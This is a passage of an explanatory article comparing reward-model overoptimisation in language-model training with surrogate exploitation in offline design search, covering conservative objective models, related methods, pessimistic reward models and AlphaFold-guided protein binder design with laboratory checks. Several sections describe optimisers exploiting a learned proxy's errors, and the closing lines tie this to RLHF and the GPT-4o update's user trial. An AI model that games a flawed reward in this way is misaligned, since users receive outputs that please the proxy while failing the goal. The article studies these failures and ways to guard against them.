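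Collecting new labels mainly takes people's time, and training may have to wait for their judgements. Ackermann and colleagues say developers use KL penalties instead because of this expense. New labels also repeat any bias that labellers share, such as a preference for lists.

### Conservative objective models

Engineers face a similar problem when they train a surrogate on measurements of past designs and can't afford new ones during the search. If they adjust a design along the network's gradient, they often end up with one that the network overrates. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to expect this search. Their method works as follows:

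1. Take designs from the data and improve each one for 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network.
2. Update the network to fit the measured values, while lowering its scores for the designs reached by the ascent and raising its scores for the designs in the data.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, with new ascents on the updated network.
4. When training is finished, start from the best design in the data, climb for 50 steps and keep the result.

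The loss in the second step is

error on measured values + α · (average score after ascent − average score in the data).

Raising the scores of known designs stops the network from underrating everything. The method increases α when the gap in brackets exceeds a limit and reduces it when the gap is smaller. For designs described by continuous numbers, the limit was 0.5 on a standardised scale. Suppose the network scores the known designs at 1.0 on average and the designs after ascent at 4.0. The gap is 3.0, so α grows until training brings the gap down to about 0.5.

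The final search should use the same number of steps as training because the network has been trained to give conservative scores only to designs within 50 steps of the data. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average score of the designs reached this way is no higher than their average true value. The proof uses a simplified theory of neural networks, and because it covers only the average, the network can still overrate individual designs. The method is also slower than ordinary training because each update first needs 50 steps of ascent.

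The researchers tested it on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection that includes robot bodies, a robot controller with 5,126 weights, superconductors, and DNA and protein sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one. The last column shows the number of tasks on which a method came within one standard deviation of the top result.

| Method | Average normalised score | Tasks at or near the top |
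|---|---|---|
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 | 4 of 7 |
| Gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble | 0.852 | 2 of 7 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest score in an ensemble | 0.829 | 3 of 7 |
| Gradient ascent on one ordinary network | 0.750 | 3 of 7 |
| MINs, which use a generative model | 0.745 | 4 of 7 |

Most of the conservative model's advantage came from the robot tasks. On the task of designing the body of a four-legged "ant", ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.293, while the best design in the data scored 0.565. Ensembles scored between 0.445 and 0.479, still below that design. The conservative model was the only method that beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks. But on one DNA task it scored 0.945 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.977, so being conservative doesn't always help.

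In three of the seven tasks, the "true" value came from another learned model. Those results have the same weakness as experiments with a gold reward model, because the network and the model used to evaluate it may share errors.

Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) argued in *RoMA* that the method does not account for how abruptly a neural network's output can change. They smooth the network around each design before taking the next step. RoMA gave the best result on four of six Design-Bench tasks, but its average score was only slightly above the next-best method's (1.705 against 1.687).

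Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that a few steps of ascent reach only a small part of the space in which the network might be wrong. They describe these steps as an ascent on an ordinary, unregularised network. Trabucco and colleagues actually repeat the ascent on the current network throughout training, but the objection still holds. Dao and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Adding this to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%.

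*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the test itself, pointing out that researchers often assume a larger budget for checking designs than is realistic, especially where checking one could endanger a patient. A method that needs 128 attempts to produce one good design may be useless there. The paper's alternative leaves the network unchanged and trains a second one, called a critic, to distinguish new designs from those in the data, so that the search can avoid designs that look too unfamiliar. When each method could submit only one design, this one had the best average rank across tasks, 3.8 against 5.5 for the next best.

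The method closely resembles Adv-RM, since both search for high-scoring outputs and train the model to lower their scores. But a conservative model lowers the score of whatever the search finds, including good designs, whereas Adv-RM uses a second model to pick out likely errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the conservative idea to language models and claims that a policy can then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. The main difficulty the paper identifies is instability, which arises because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it.

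### Checking designs outside the model

Protein designers can also make the optimised output and measure whether it works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Designers often want a "binder", a new protein that attaches to a particular target, for example to block a protein involved in a disease. AlphaFold2, a neural network, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and gives confidence scores for the prediction.

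BindCraft (Pacesa et al., 2025) designs proteins that bind a target by optimising their sequences through AlphaFold2. *Discontinuous Epitope Fragments as Sufficient Target Templates for Efficient Binder Design* (Deng, Hou et al., 2025) describes the procedure. The program starts with a random binder sequence, represented by adjustable numbers for the amino acids at each position. A version of AlphaFold2 for groups of proteins predicts how the binder and the target fit together. The program combines the confidence scores with geometric measures such as compactness, then backpropagates through AlphaFold2 to improve the sequence. AlphaFold2's weights stay fixed, like those of a reward model during policy training. Finally, the program tries random mutations and keeps those that improve the score.

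This search exploits AlphaFold2's biases. Deng and colleagues report that proteins designed this way tend to have overly dense cores and dissolve poorly. They attribute this to networks that model short-range contacts well but the whole protein less well. They also cite a study in which confidence scores identified real interactions between proteins with less than 10% accuracy. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a binder will work.

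BindCraft uses several checks. A second network, ProteinMPNN, rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, which makes the protein easier to produce and dissolve. This replaces much of the sequence that the gradient had optimised but keeps the contact surface. Another version of AlphaFold2, trained only on single proteins, then predicts the structure again.

*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* gives the default thresholds. One confidence score for the contact surface must exceed 0.5, and the new prediction must place the binder within 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) of its original position. Physics-based filters also reject designs with faults such as too many unpaired hydrogen-bond donors. These filters are a more independent check, because the two versions of AlphaFold2 are closely related and may share errors.

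The surviving designs are then tested in a laboratory. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. For older methods based on physical energy functions, *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* gives success rates generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target. The targets and tests differ, so the ratio between these figures does not measure how much the gradient helped. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* found that screening alone, using structure predictors to filter physics-based designs, had already raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

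The practical difference is still large. If 10% of designs work, testing 22 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one binder. Reaching the same chance takes about 230 tests if 1% work, and about 23,000 if 0.01% work.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TorchCraft*, applied the same approach to the newer AlphaFold3, which can also model other molecules such as drugs. They generated 3,000 small proteins for each of four targets, filtered them by computer and tested a selection in the laboratory. They found binders for all four, and for all four targets in a separate test with small antibody fragments. None of these sequences needed rewriting by a second model.

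The researchers measured each binder's strength by its dissociation constant, roughly the concentration at which it occupies half of the target molecules. Lower values mean tighter binding. The representative small proteins had values from 2 to 60 nanomolar, and the antibody fragments from 24 to 354. These values measure binding directly, but success on every target doesn't mean that most designs worked.

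The researchers still faced part of the problem that rewriting sequences with ProteinMPNN addresses. They added a term to the objective that keeps the mix of amino acids close to that of the rewritten sequences. For one target, proteins designed with this term were easier to produce than those from an earlier round without it. *TorchCraft* also warns against reading computational pass rates as experimental success rates. One of its computer tests scored designs with the same AlphaFold3 weights that had produced them.

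This warning applies to other recent results. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) starts from a generative model of proteins and searches among its outputs with methods such as best-of-n sampling. Given equal computing time, its designs passed computational tests much more often than those from methods like BindCraft. Starting from a generative model probably helps keep the designs realistic, as a reference policy does for text. But the scores that guided the search came from the same criteria that defined success, so the result shows better optimisation of the proxy but doesn't establish how often the designs would succeed in the laboratory. Deng and colleagues' own improvement, which gives the predictor only the part of the target around the binding site, raised computational success by up to 80% and also needs laboratory confirmation.

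Laboratory tests make a flawed proxy much less dangerous. If a design scores highly only because of an error in AlphaFold2, it fails to bind, and the designers discard it. They can tolerate many such failures because they need only a few successes. A laboratory measurement doesn't depend on the predictor, but it is still narrower than the final goal, since a protein that binds its target may not work as a medicine.

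A language model trained on human preferences has to answer new questions, and its developers can't test every answer before a user reads it. They can ask people to judge a sample, but those people may share the biases of the labellers whose judgements trained the reward model. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness.
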